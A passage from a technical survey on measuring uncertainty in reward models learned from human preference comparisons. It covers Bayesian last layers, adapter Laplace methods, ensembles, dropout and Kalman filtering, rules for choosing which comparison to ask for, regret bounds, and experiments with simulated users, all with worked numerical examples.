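Suppose an embedding has two numbers, for accuracy and friendliness, and λ is 1. A person makes eight comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally friendly, and prefers the more accurate response in four of them. Then p is 0.5, each comparison adds 0.25 to the accuracy entry of H, and the diagonal entries of H are 3 and 1. The comparisons reduce the variance of the accuracy weight from 1 to 0.33 but leave the variance of the friendliness weight at 1. A response with an unusual amount of friendliness therefore has a very uncertain reward.

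The factor p(1 − p) changes whenever θ does, so a program that learns continually would have to recompute the whole sum. *RewardUQ* leaves the factor out, as earlier work did, so each comparison adds a fixed term. Because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, this overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. In the example, the accuracy variance becomes 0.11 instead of 0.33. Tuning λ and the interval width can partly compensate.

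### Why this is also a Gaussian process

Take any list of responses. Their rewards are all weighted sums of the same normally distributed θ, so the rewards are jointly normal, as a Gaussian process requires. The prior mean is zero, and the covariance of two rewards is

k(x, x′) = E[zᵀθ · θᵀz′] = zᵀz′ / λ

A Bayesian linear head on fixed features is therefore a Gaussian process whose kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, divided by λ. The Gaussian process calculation gives the same posterior as the calculation with H, but its matrix grows with the number of responses. H has one row per feature, so with 4,000 features it takes up about 128 megabytes regardless of the number of comparisons.

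Under the dot product kernel, the rewards for slow and fast in the cup example have a covariance of −1, so evidence that one is good is evidence that the other is bad. Under the distance kernel, the two rewards were almost unrelated. With d features, the dot product kernel also has only d independent directions of uncertainty, so enough varied comparisons can bring the variance close to 0 for every possible response, including ones unlike anything a person has judged. The distance kernel would still give those unfamiliar responses a variance close to 1.

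Freezing the network also leaves uncertainty about the features out of the posterior, which covers only their weights. If two responses have the same embedding, the posterior puts all its probability on their rewards being equal, even if a person could see an important difference between them.

### Laplace on low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights trained when fine-tuning a large network. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

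Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model with adapters in the ordinary way and then apply the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. The predicted rewards stay the same, and each gains a variance. To compute it, they approximate the network by a linear function of its adapter weights near the trained values. If g is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to those weights, the variance is

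gᵀH⁻¹g

This is the last-layer formula with the gradient in place of the embedding. Because the adapters sit inside the network, the posterior now includes some uncertainty about the features. However, this requires a gradient for every response and a much larger Hessian. A language model contains many adapted matrices, so it can have millions of adapter weights. A full Hessian would then have trillions of entries, so a program has to store a simplified version.

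Yang and colleagues also combine several such models by averaging their rewards, and treat the models' errors as independent. With five equally uncertain models, the variance of the average is a fifth of each model's variance. This estimate is optimistic for models trained on the same labels, and it ignores how much the five predicted rewards differ.

### Ensembles

An ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predicted rewards, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. Researchers can train each member on a different random resample of the comparisons so that the members differ in more than their random initializations. Training K full networks takes K times as much computation as training one, so researchers who work with language models often train K small networks, called heads, on one shared embedding, or K sets of adapters.

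The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can distort this standard deviation. Suppose three models give response A rewards of 1, 5 and 9, and response B rewards of 0, 4 and 8. In all three, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but the standard deviation of A's reward is 4. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero, and reports that researchers often overlook this step.

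The details of training determine whether an ensemble's heads disagree about what they have not learned. In the example with accuracy and friendliness, friendliness doesn't vary in the comparisons, so fitting them doesn't change a linear head's friendliness weight. Each head's weight stays at its random starting value, so the heads disagree about friendliness, as they should. But the usual penalty on large weights pulls all of these weights to zero, which removes the disagreement. Resampling the comparisons does not restore it, because friendliness doesn't vary in any resample either. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) criticize resampling in general for having no source of uncertainty outside the observed data.

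Two remedies are common. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random initial weights instead of towards zero. Osband and colleagues add a second network with fixed random weights to each member. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to correct for the fixed one. Elsewhere, the fixed networks keep giving different rewards, much as samples from a prior would. Osband and colleagues proved that this approach is efficient for linear models.

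### Epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes a more general design, in which a network takes a random index as an extra input. Each value of the index gives one reward function, and varying the index shows how much the plausible functions differ. An ensemble is the special case in which the index selects a member.

The design includes a test of its uncertainty called joint prediction, in which the model predicts two answers together. In the earlier example, the forecast of a single answer is 50–50 both for the stranger, who strongly prefers either slow or fast, and for the person known to be indifferent. But the stranger will give the same answer twice with probability 0.79, and the indifferent person with probability 0.5. Joint prediction can therefore show whether a model distinguishes a lack of knowledge from randomness.

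On a benchmark of synthetic classification problems, a design called the epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it was less than twice the size of one of them. After tuning, all the methods predicted single labels about equally well. Dwaracherla and colleagues found the same pattern for language-model rewards. They trained an ensemble of 10 heads and a single head on 40,000 comparisons each, on top of a frozen Gemini Nano model. The two predicted single choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting pairs of choices. A larger reward model supplied those choices, so the test shows that the method can capture one network's uncertainty about another, and people may be harder to predict.

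Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use a larger version to study how many labels uncertainty saves. One head gives the main estimate of the reward. The model also has 100 fixed random networks and 100 trainable ones, and each plausible reward function is the sum of the main estimate, one fixed network and one trainable network. Training the main head also updates the underlying 9-billion-parameter language model, but training the other heads does not. The extra heads add well under 5 percent to the number of parameters. Uncertainty is the variance, across the 100 functions, of the predicted probability that one response beats another. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change that probability, so this measure avoids the problem that the centring penalty addresses.

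### Dropout

Dropout, originally a method for preventing overfitting, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each layer feeds the next. To estimate the uncertainty in a reward, a program leaves dropout on after training, predicts the reward many times with different units switched off, and takes the standard deviation of the predictions. This requires training only one network, and if dropout acts only near the output, the program can reuse most of the computation for each prediction.

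The quality of the approximation is disputed. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite two studies that found it poor. A linear head makes one weakness easy to see. If each unit is off with probability q, and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate, the variance of the reward is

q/(1 − q) · Σ (θᵢzᵢ)²

This formula does not include the number of comparisons, and a feature with a fitted weight of zero contributes nothing. In the example with accuracy and friendliness, the answers about accuracy split evenly and there are none about friendliness, so with the usual penalty on large weights both fitted weights are zero. Dropout then gives a variance of zero for both, whereas the Bayesian last layer gives variances of 0.33 and 1. Deeper networks behave less simply, but someone must choose their dropout rate too.

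### Kalman filtering in a subspace

Most of these methods reprocess all earlier comparisons when a new answer arrives, but Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF uses only the newest answer. It keeps a normal distribution over the reward network's weights and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the weights and treats each answer as a measurement.

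The covariance matrix of all the weights would be too large, even for small networks. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, and their covariance matrix has about 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF restricts the weights to

θ = As + θ*

where θ* is a starting point, s is a list of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that converts changes in s into changes in the weights. The covariance matrix of s has only 40,000 entries. To find A and θ*, the program trains the network briefly on a few initial comparisons and extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. Random directions also work, and when the subspace is large enough they can do as well or better.

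For each answer, the filter computes the predicted probability p that the person picks the first option, and the gradient g of p with respect to s. Let y be 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise, V the assumed variance of the answer, and μ and Σ the current mean and covariance of s. The update is

μ ← μ + Σg · (y − p) / (gᵀΣg + V)

Σ ← Σ − Σg gᵀΣ / (gᵀΣg + V)

A surprising answer moves the mean further, and the covariance shrinks along the direction that the comparison tested. As a check, suppose the only unknown is the reward gap between two options, with a standard normal prior and V = 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip. After one answer, the filter gives the gap a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.80, close to the exact values of 0.41 and 0.83 under the Bradley–Terry model.

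To measure uncertainty, the program samples as many values of s as needed, converts each into a full network and compares the networks' predictions. In Zhou and Biyik's simulated tasks, training was about 5 times faster than with an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than with sampling of the last layer. But the posterior does not include uncertainty about directions outside the subspace, and it has a single peak, so it suits one annotator better than a group with conflicting preferences. Zhou and Biyik do not know whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

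A language model can also adapt to new examples without changing its weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model that takes a few demonstrations of a preference as part of its input and infers a posterior over the reward from them.

### Models that predict a variance for each response

Some reward models output a mean r and a variance s² for each response. They look similar to the models above, but their variance usually describes randomness in the reward itself. The model treats the reward as a new draw from a normal distribution with mean r and variance s² each time someone judges the response. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so more data would improve the estimate of s² without making s² smaller.

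The extra randomness pulls predicted choices towards 50 percent. If the mean rewards of two responses differ by 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the response with the higher mean will be chosen 88 percent of the time. If each reward also has a variance of 2, the prediction falls to about 78 percent. A gap of 1.24 with no variance gives the same prediction, so separating the two explanations requires patterns across many pairs, not just comparisons of this one. The predicted variance may also not be large for an unfamiliar response, because it is the output of a fitted network and can be as wrong there as the mean.

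The variance of a predicted answer, coded as 0 or 1, splits exactly into the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = variance of p over the plausible reward functions + average of p(1 − p)

For the stranger with the cup, p is 0.88 or 0.12 with equal probability. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.145 is epistemic and 0.105 is aleatoric. For the indifferent person, all 0.25 is aleatoric. A single network with a variance output gives only one value of p for each pair, so its epistemic part is zero.

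Researchers can combine the approaches, for example by training an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and variance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents aleatoric uncertainty with random hidden factors for each response and epistemic uncertainty with random last-layer weights. A common shortcut is to treat a small gap between two predicted rewards as a sign of uncertainty, but this cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge about someone's preferences from that person's indifference between the two options.

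### Comparing the methods on language models

Most studies of language-model rewards use one method of measuring uncertainty and test it on one application. *RewardUQ* trained four methods in the same way and compared their predictions on held-out preference data. It did not use the reward models to train a language model, so it does not show which method leads to better behaviour.

| Method | What training changes | Uncertainty | Largest language model |
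| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen model | Standard deviation of 20 rewards | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of rank-16 adapters, each with a linear head | Standard deviation of 8 rewards | 4 billion |
| Dropout | The language model itself | Standard deviation over 20 dropout patterns | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on a frozen model | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) | 32 billion |

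The dropout method trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is how much training increased its log probability.

Each method started either from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of those models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 set (273,000). The test set was RewardBench, which contains comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning.

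The basic accuracy measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. *RewardUQ* also gives each reward an interval around its predicted value and calls a prediction confident if the two intervals don't overlap. A ranking score adds credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

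Here a is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all predictions that are confident and true or confident and false. A model with 80 percent accuracy scores 0.46 if 50 percent of its predictions are confident and true and 5 percent are confident and false. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. A model with 90 percent accuracy scores 0.62 even if it reports no uncertainty, so that every prediction counts as confident.

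*RewardUQ* uses two measures of calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the difference between that probability and the observed frequency. The bound calibration error does the same for the ends of the intervals, but counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them. Very wide intervals would therefore get a perfect result on this second measure, so *RewardUQ* also needs the ranking score.

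The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered most. Both methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen model. With Qwen, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can change the features during training. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns that *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

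Part of the starting model's effect comes from additional preference data. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons, over 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. It makes sense to start from such a model when one is available, but the result is little evidence about learning a new kind of preference from a few hundred labels. The ranking score also depends on accuracy, so a better starting model tends to score higher even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

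Calibration differed less between methods. For the Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The smaller models' predictions clustered near 50 percent and were slightly overconfident when they favoured one response. The main exception to the low errors was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the bound error rose sharply.

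*RewardUQ* builds an interval for each response's reward separately, so the intervals only roughly measure the uncertainty about which response is better. Suppose two responses have the same embedding and each reward has an interval of plus or minus 1. A linear head must give both the same reward, so the gap is exactly zero, but combining the two intervals gives a gap between −2 and 2, or a probability between 12 and 88 percent that the first response is preferred. The posterior variance of the gap, (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′), accounts for the correlation between the two rewards and is zero here.

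## Choosing which comparison to ask for, and what can be proved

Collecting people's answers is the most demanding part of preference learning, and some comparisons are much more informative than others. A comparison is wasted if the order of the two options is already clear or if the person likes them equally. Active querying uses the posterior to choose each comparison by how informative its answer is expected to be. The right choice also depends on whether the goal is to learn the whole reward function or only to find the best option.

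### Information gain

The information gain of a question is the expected reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about the reward function. Bits measure entropy. A yes-or-no answer in which "yes" has probability p has entropy

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.53 bits when p is 0.88, and 0 when the answer is certain.

The entropy of a reward function with hundreds of values is hard to compute, but information is symmetric. The information that an answer q and a reward function f carry about each other is the average of

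log₂ [ P(f, q) / (P(f)·P(q)) ]

Writing P(f, q) as P(f | q)·P(q) turns this into the expected drop in the entropy of f once the program hears q. Writing it as P(q | f)·P(f) gives the same number as the expected drop in the entropy of q if the program learned f. Bıyık and colleagues use the latter form, which involves only the entropy of a single answer:

information gain = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

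Here p is the probability that the person picks the first option under one reward function, and both averages are over the posterior. The term h(average of p) is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The average of h(p) is low when each plausible reward function makes the answer nearly certain, so the person should find the question easy. The rule therefore favours questions that are hard for the program to predict and easy for the person to answer.

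For the stranger who strongly prefers either a slow or a fast robot, p is either 0.88 or 0.12, so asking yields 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits of information. For the person known to like both equally, p is 0.5 under every plausible reward function, so asking yields none.

### Why an answer carries less than one bit

In the Gaussian process example, the gap between A and B has a standard normal prior and the comparison noise is 1, so the probability p = Φ(gap) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaged over that range, h(p) is 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721, so the first comparison yields 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits.

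If the person picks A, the predicted probability that A wins again rises to two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average of h(p) stays at 0.721 because the answer moves probability from each value of p below one half to 1 − p, and h(p) = h(1 − p). Repeating the question would therefore give 0.918 − 0.721 = 0.197 bits of information. Comparing A with itself would give none, since p is 0.5 whatever the reward function is.

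An answer provides a full bit of information only if the program predicts that both options are equally likely to be chosen and the person never errs. In the first comparison, the person's randomness accounts for 0.721 bits of the answer's entropy. The same question would yield about 0.90 bits with a comparison noise of 0.1, and only about 0.10 bits with a noise of 2.

These numbers set a lower bound on how many answers are needed to learn a person's ranking. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 21.8 bits. That requires at least 22 answers from a person who never errs, or about 78 if each answer carries 0.279 bits.

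### Volume removal

An earlier rule, volume removal, ignores the person's randomness. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* explains that finding the best questions is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, and that Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal as a practical substitute. When the person picks A, multiplying by the likelihood removes a share 1 − P(A preferred) of the total weight on the reward functions. The rule chooses the question that removes the most in the worse of the two cases, so it maximises

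min( P(A preferred), P(B preferred) )

The largest possible value is 0.5, and every question with a 50–50 forecast reaches it, including a comparison of an option with itself. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proved that identical options are a global optimum of volume removal. The rule can still work in practice because the search for a question often stops at a local optimum with two different options. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that even then, the two robot movements can be almost indistinguishable, which makes the question hard to answer.

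Letting people reply "about equal" removes the degenerate optimum, because the program can predict that reply when the options are identical. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that choosing comparisons by information gain led to faster learning, whether or not that reply was allowed.

### Choice variance and Thompson sampling

Another rule is to ask about the pair for which p varies most across the plausible reward functions. This choice variance is the epistemic part of the answer's variance, and Asghari and colleagues use it for language models. It is zero when the two options are identical, and it usually ranks questions similarly to information gain.

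The variance of the reward gap is a poorer guide to which comparison to ask for. If the gap between two options has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, its size is quite uncertain, but the answer is almost certain, so asking would provide little information.

The table compares the rules after the person has picked A over B. The expected best reward is the average reward of the option the program would pick after receiving the next answer.

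| Next question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Choice variance | Expected best reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or A | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.282 |
| A or B | 0.333 | 0.197 | 0.056 | 0.282 |
| A or C | 0.490 | 0.278 | 0.083 | 0.547 |
| B or C | 0.372 | 0.347 | 0.097 | 0.485 |

Volume removal would compare A with itself. Information gain and choice variance both select the comparison between B and C, although the forecast for it is 63–37 and the forecast for A against C is almost even. B and C are the least similar options, so the gap between them is probably larger and the person's answer more reliable.

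Thompson sampling chooses questions without scoring them. The program draws two reward functions from the posterior, finds the best option under each, and asks the person to compare those options. Each draw therefore selects an option with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017) applies this method to Gaussian processes in an algorithm called KernelSelfSparring, which can also show the person more than two options at once.

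After "A over B", the posterior probability of being the best option is 44 percent for C, 39 percent for A and 16 percent for B. C has the highest probability, although nobody has judged it, because its reward is the most uncertain. The two draws pick the same option 38 percent of the time. If the program redraws when this happens, the query compares A and C 56 percent of the time, B and C 23 percent, and A and B 21 percent.

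### Learning the reward everywhere or finding the best option

The last column of the table shows why no rule suits every purpose. If the program had to choose now, it would pick A, with an expected reward of 0.282. Asking about A and C nearly doubles the expected reward of its eventual choice, because the answer could decide which of the two it picks. Asking about B and C gives more bits of information but raises the expected reward less, since some of that information is about how bad B is. Repeating the comparison of A and B gives 0.197 bits but doesn't raise the expected reward. If A wins again, the program still picks A, and if B wins, the two answers cancel and all three options have an expected reward of zero.

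The knowledge gradient, a rule from Bayesian optimisation, selects the question with the highest value in that column. It suits a person who wants one good setting for a robot or one good prompt for a language model. A reward model used to train another system needs to be accurate over a wider range of behaviours, because training moves the system through many of them and could settle on any that the reward model overrates. Selecting questions by information gain about the whole reward function suits that purpose better, though some questions will be about behaviours that the system never produces.

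All of these rules look only one question ahead, and searching for the best question can be slow. In a driving simulation that Stanford ILIAD tested, choosing questions one at a time took 79 seconds per question, compared with about 5 when the program chose ten at once. A batch of the ten highest-scoring questions tends to contain near-duplicates, and once the person has answered one, the others like it are much less useful. One remedy is to start with a larger set of good questions, then repeatedly find the two most similar and drop the one with the lower score.

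### Labels needed to order every pair

Bounds show how the number of labels needed grows with the difficulty of the problem. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a program that is given a fixed list of pairs and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find the preferred option in every pair. They assume that the reward is linear in d known features, so the reward gap of a pair is again wᵀψ, and that the feature difference ψ has length at most 1. They also assume that the person answers by the Bradley–Terry model and that no gap is zero.

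Let λ be the share of labels that each pair receives. The difficulty of the problem is

ρ = min over λ of max over pairs of ψᵀH(λ)⁻¹ψ / (wᵀψ)²

H(λ) = Σ λ·p(1 − p)·ψψᵀ

The numerator is roughly the number of labels times the variance of a pair's estimated gap, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The best allocation λ therefore gives more precise estimates for pairs that are nearly tied. If the list contains a single pair with a gap of 0.1, the person picks the better option 52.5 percent of the time and ρ is about 400. Halving the gap makes ρ about four times as large.

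Zhao and Jun proved that their method needs at most

Õ( ρ + d²/m )

labels, where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors and m is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the pairs. The d²/m term mainly pays for a warm-up phase that makes the estimates reliable. After it, the program works in rounds, drops the pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly different from zero, and concentrates on the rest. At the end it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the reward model to the new answers, because the error bound requires questions that do not depend on the answers used in the fit.

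They also proved a lower bound proportional to 8mρ for any method that succeeds on every such problem, where m is calculated at the largest gap allowed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the ρ term of their method is therefore within a factor of 1/(8m) of the best possible. This factor is 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2 and 19 if gaps can reach 5.

A bound of this kind is called instance-dependent because it is smaller for easier problems. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case, and the methods behind them often chose the pair with the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule that chooses the pair maximising

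width of the interval on either side of the estimate − |estimated gap|

A wide interval that lies entirely above zero gets a negative score, since the order of that pair is already clear. The paper compares this scoring rule with choosing the widest interval on d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. Choosing the widest interval takes Õ(d/ε²) labels, while the scoring rule takes Õ(d + 1/ε²). With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

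This rule selects near-ties, which information gain tends to avoid. It does so because a program that must order every pair correctly has to resolve the near-ties eventually, however little information each answer provides. But as the gap between two options approaches zero, ρ grows without limit, so the program would never stop questioning a person who is truly indifferent between them. Few applications need this guarantee in full, because misordering two almost equally good options usually does little harm.

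### Optimistic schemes that waste comparisons

A program that trains a language model while collecting labels has to produce good responses and learn from them at the same time. Many methods handle this with optimism, which means treating an option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. The program then either gets a good response or learns that the response is worse than assumed. But a comparison gives information about a response only relative to the one shown beside it.

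Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some optimistic schemes can keep asking for the wrong comparisons for an extremely long time. In their setting, the program chooses among a finite set of responses to a single prompt, the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and rewards lie between 0 and r_max. The goal is to maximize expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

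One of their examples has a good response with reward 1 and two bad ones with reward 0. A method called VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current model and measures rewards relative to a fixed baseline, which here mostly produces the good response. If the first comparison is between bad responses, the optimistic reward function gives the good response the lowest possible reward, because that makes the others look best relative to the baseline. The model then almost stops producing the good response and keeps comparing bad ones, which gives no information about the good one.

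Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16 percent, the model stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable objective for

½·exp(r_max/β)

rounds, provided that r_max/β is at least 3. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1 this is about 11,000 rounds, and with β = 0.05 it is about 243 million. They note that β is usually small in practice.

Always comparing the current model's response with one from the fixed reference model does not solve the problem. If the reference model nearly always gives a terrible response, the current model's response wins nearly every time, so the answers don't show which of two much better responses is preferable. The lower bound for this case is weaker. With probability at least 1/64, the shortfall is at least 0.01 for a number of rounds that grows as r_max increases and as the reference model gives the better responses less often.

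Their own scheme compares a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and measures optimism relative to the latest model instead of a fixed baseline. Its regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

times a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T, and a factor c^β. Here c limits how much more often the reference model may give a clearly worse response than a better one. The exponent is close to ½ for small β and is ⅔ for β = 1. The older methods have √T guarantees, but with factors exponential in quantities such as r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing those factors. Their proof does not cover models that answer many different prompts.

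Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus for comparisons whose features the earlier data cover poorly. They assume a linear reward on d known features. Their regret bound contains the term √(dT/γ), where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space. Without any condition on coverage, the term is d√T. Both have a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights. Their feature differences have length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T. At best, good coverage can improve the logarithmic factors, although they present the coverage-based bound as an improvement on the worst case.

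### Regret bounds for kernel and Gaussian process models

A preference bandit, also called a duelling bandit, is a program that repeatedly chooses two options, learns which one the person prefers, and tries to choose good options throughout. Its regret after T comparisons is

R(T) = Σ [ r(best) − ½·(r(x) + r(x′)) ]

where x and x′ are the options in each comparison. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall approaches zero.

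For Gaussian process and other kernel methods, the bounds depend on the maximum information gain Γ(T), which measures how much there is to learn. Γ(T) is the largest value of ½·ln det(I + K/λ) over any T comparisons, where K is their covariance matrix under the preference kernel and λ is a constant that acts as a noise level. It grows as d·log T for a linear reward and as a power of log T for the squared-exponential kernel that Chu and Ghahramani used. For the rougher Matérn kernels it grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)), where ν sets the smoothness.

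*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of Õ(√(Γ(T)·T)). The proof assumes that the true reward is a fixed function whose roughness under a known kernel is below a known limit, and that the person follows the Bradley–Terry model. Pásztor and colleagues (2024) had proved a bound of Õ(Γ(T)·√T/m²) under the same model. If rewards range from −5 to 5, 1/m is about 22,000, so the factor 1/m² in the older bound is nearly 500 million. The older bound can also be useless for rough functions. With four features and ν = 1.5, it grows as T^1.07, faster than the regret of a program that never learns, while the newer bound grows as T^0.79.

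The factor 1/m arises because an answer about two options of very different quality is nearly certain and reveals little about the size of the gap. The algorithm of Kayal and colleagues avoids most such questions. In each round it asks about the pairs of remaining options whose gaps are most uncertain. It then discards every option that, even on an optimistic estimate, would lose to some other remaining option more than half the time. Soon only good options are left, so p is close to 0.5 for every pair and p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of ¼. The questions within a round do not depend on that round's answers, which allows narrower confidence intervals. The algorithm takes at most five rounds to make about 65,000 comparisons.

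Their result also gives the number of labels needed to find an option that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε. This number is Õ(d/ε²) for a linear reward, Õ(1/ε²) for the squared-exponential kernel with a fixed number of features, and Õ(1/ε^(2+d/ν)) for Matérn kernels. The Matérn rate matches a known lower bound for learning from numerical scores. The two results assume different noise, so the comparison is informal, but it suggests that getting at most one bit per answer need not change how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks.

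Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, extend the theory to general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps every reward function that fits the answers well enough and chooses the pair that maximises

r̂(x) + r̂(x′) + ω(x, x′)

Here r̂ is the best-fitting reward function, and ω is the most that any two of the reward functions the program has kept differ on the gap in reward between x and x′. Since ω is zero when the two options are identical, the bonus favours comparing different options until little uncertainty remains about which is best.

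The regret bound depends on the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class, and on an eluder dimension. The latter is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each answer could still be surprising to a program that had fitted all the earlier ones. For linear rewards, the bound becomes

Õ( d√T + d³/m )

The first term matches a lower bound that Li and colleagues proved in 2024, so no method can make it grow more slowly with d and T. Their Thompson sampling method has a guarantee of Õ(d√T/m). Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as observing rewards directly.

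That conclusion applies to very large T. With ten features and rewards between −5 and 5, d³/m is about 22 million. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret until T is over 2 million comparisons. The result therefore describes how regret scales, but it can't be used to predict how many labels a project with a few hundred comparisons will need. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave open how to run GINOP efficiently for general classes such as neural networks.

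People often compare whole sequences of actions, such as two complete drives, instead of single options. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) gives a method for this case, and its regret grows more slowly than T. It is still unknown whether the method can achieve the best possible rate, because the only known way to achieve that rate does not work when feedback covers a whole sequence.

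### What the proofs assume

All these theorems assume that the person has one fixed reward function, that it belongs to a class the program knows, that the stated likelihood gives the correct probability of every answer, and that the person's errors are independent across answers. Information gain is calculated from the same likelihood, so a program that underestimates the noise will also overestimate how informative an answer will be.

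Independence matters most for near-ties, where the bounds rely on errors averaging out. Suppose a person picks the better of two options with probability 0.6. If the errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 percent of the time. If the person instead forms an impression once and repeats it, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single answer. The program would still become almost certain of the order, because it treats the repeated answers as independent.

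## Experiments with simulated users

A researcher can make the assumptions behind these proofs hold by replacing the person with a simulated user. The true reward is then known, so the researcher can measure how close the learned reward is to it, or how much true reward the trained agent earns. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on people as too slow for comparing many algorithms.

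Most simulated users answer in one of two ways. An oracle always picks the option with the higher true reward. A noisy user picks each option with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. The method being tested often assumes this same model as its likelihood, which makes the test circular.

Oracles avoid this problem but make close comparisons too informative. Suppose the rewards of two options are known to differ by 0.1, with either equally likely to be higher. An oracle's answer gives 1 bit of information. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better option only 52.5 percent of the time, so that person's answer gives 0.002 bits. Rules that select comparisons with 50–50 forecasts therefore seem better with an oracle than they would with a person.

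### Simulated driving

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) is an early test of active querying with a driving simulator. For each question, the program used volume removal to construct two new drives and searched over the starting positions and the cars' controls to do so. The simulated user was an oracle whose reward was a weighted sum of five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, keeping speed, keeping heading and avoiding collisions. The learner used the same five features, so it only had to find the weights.

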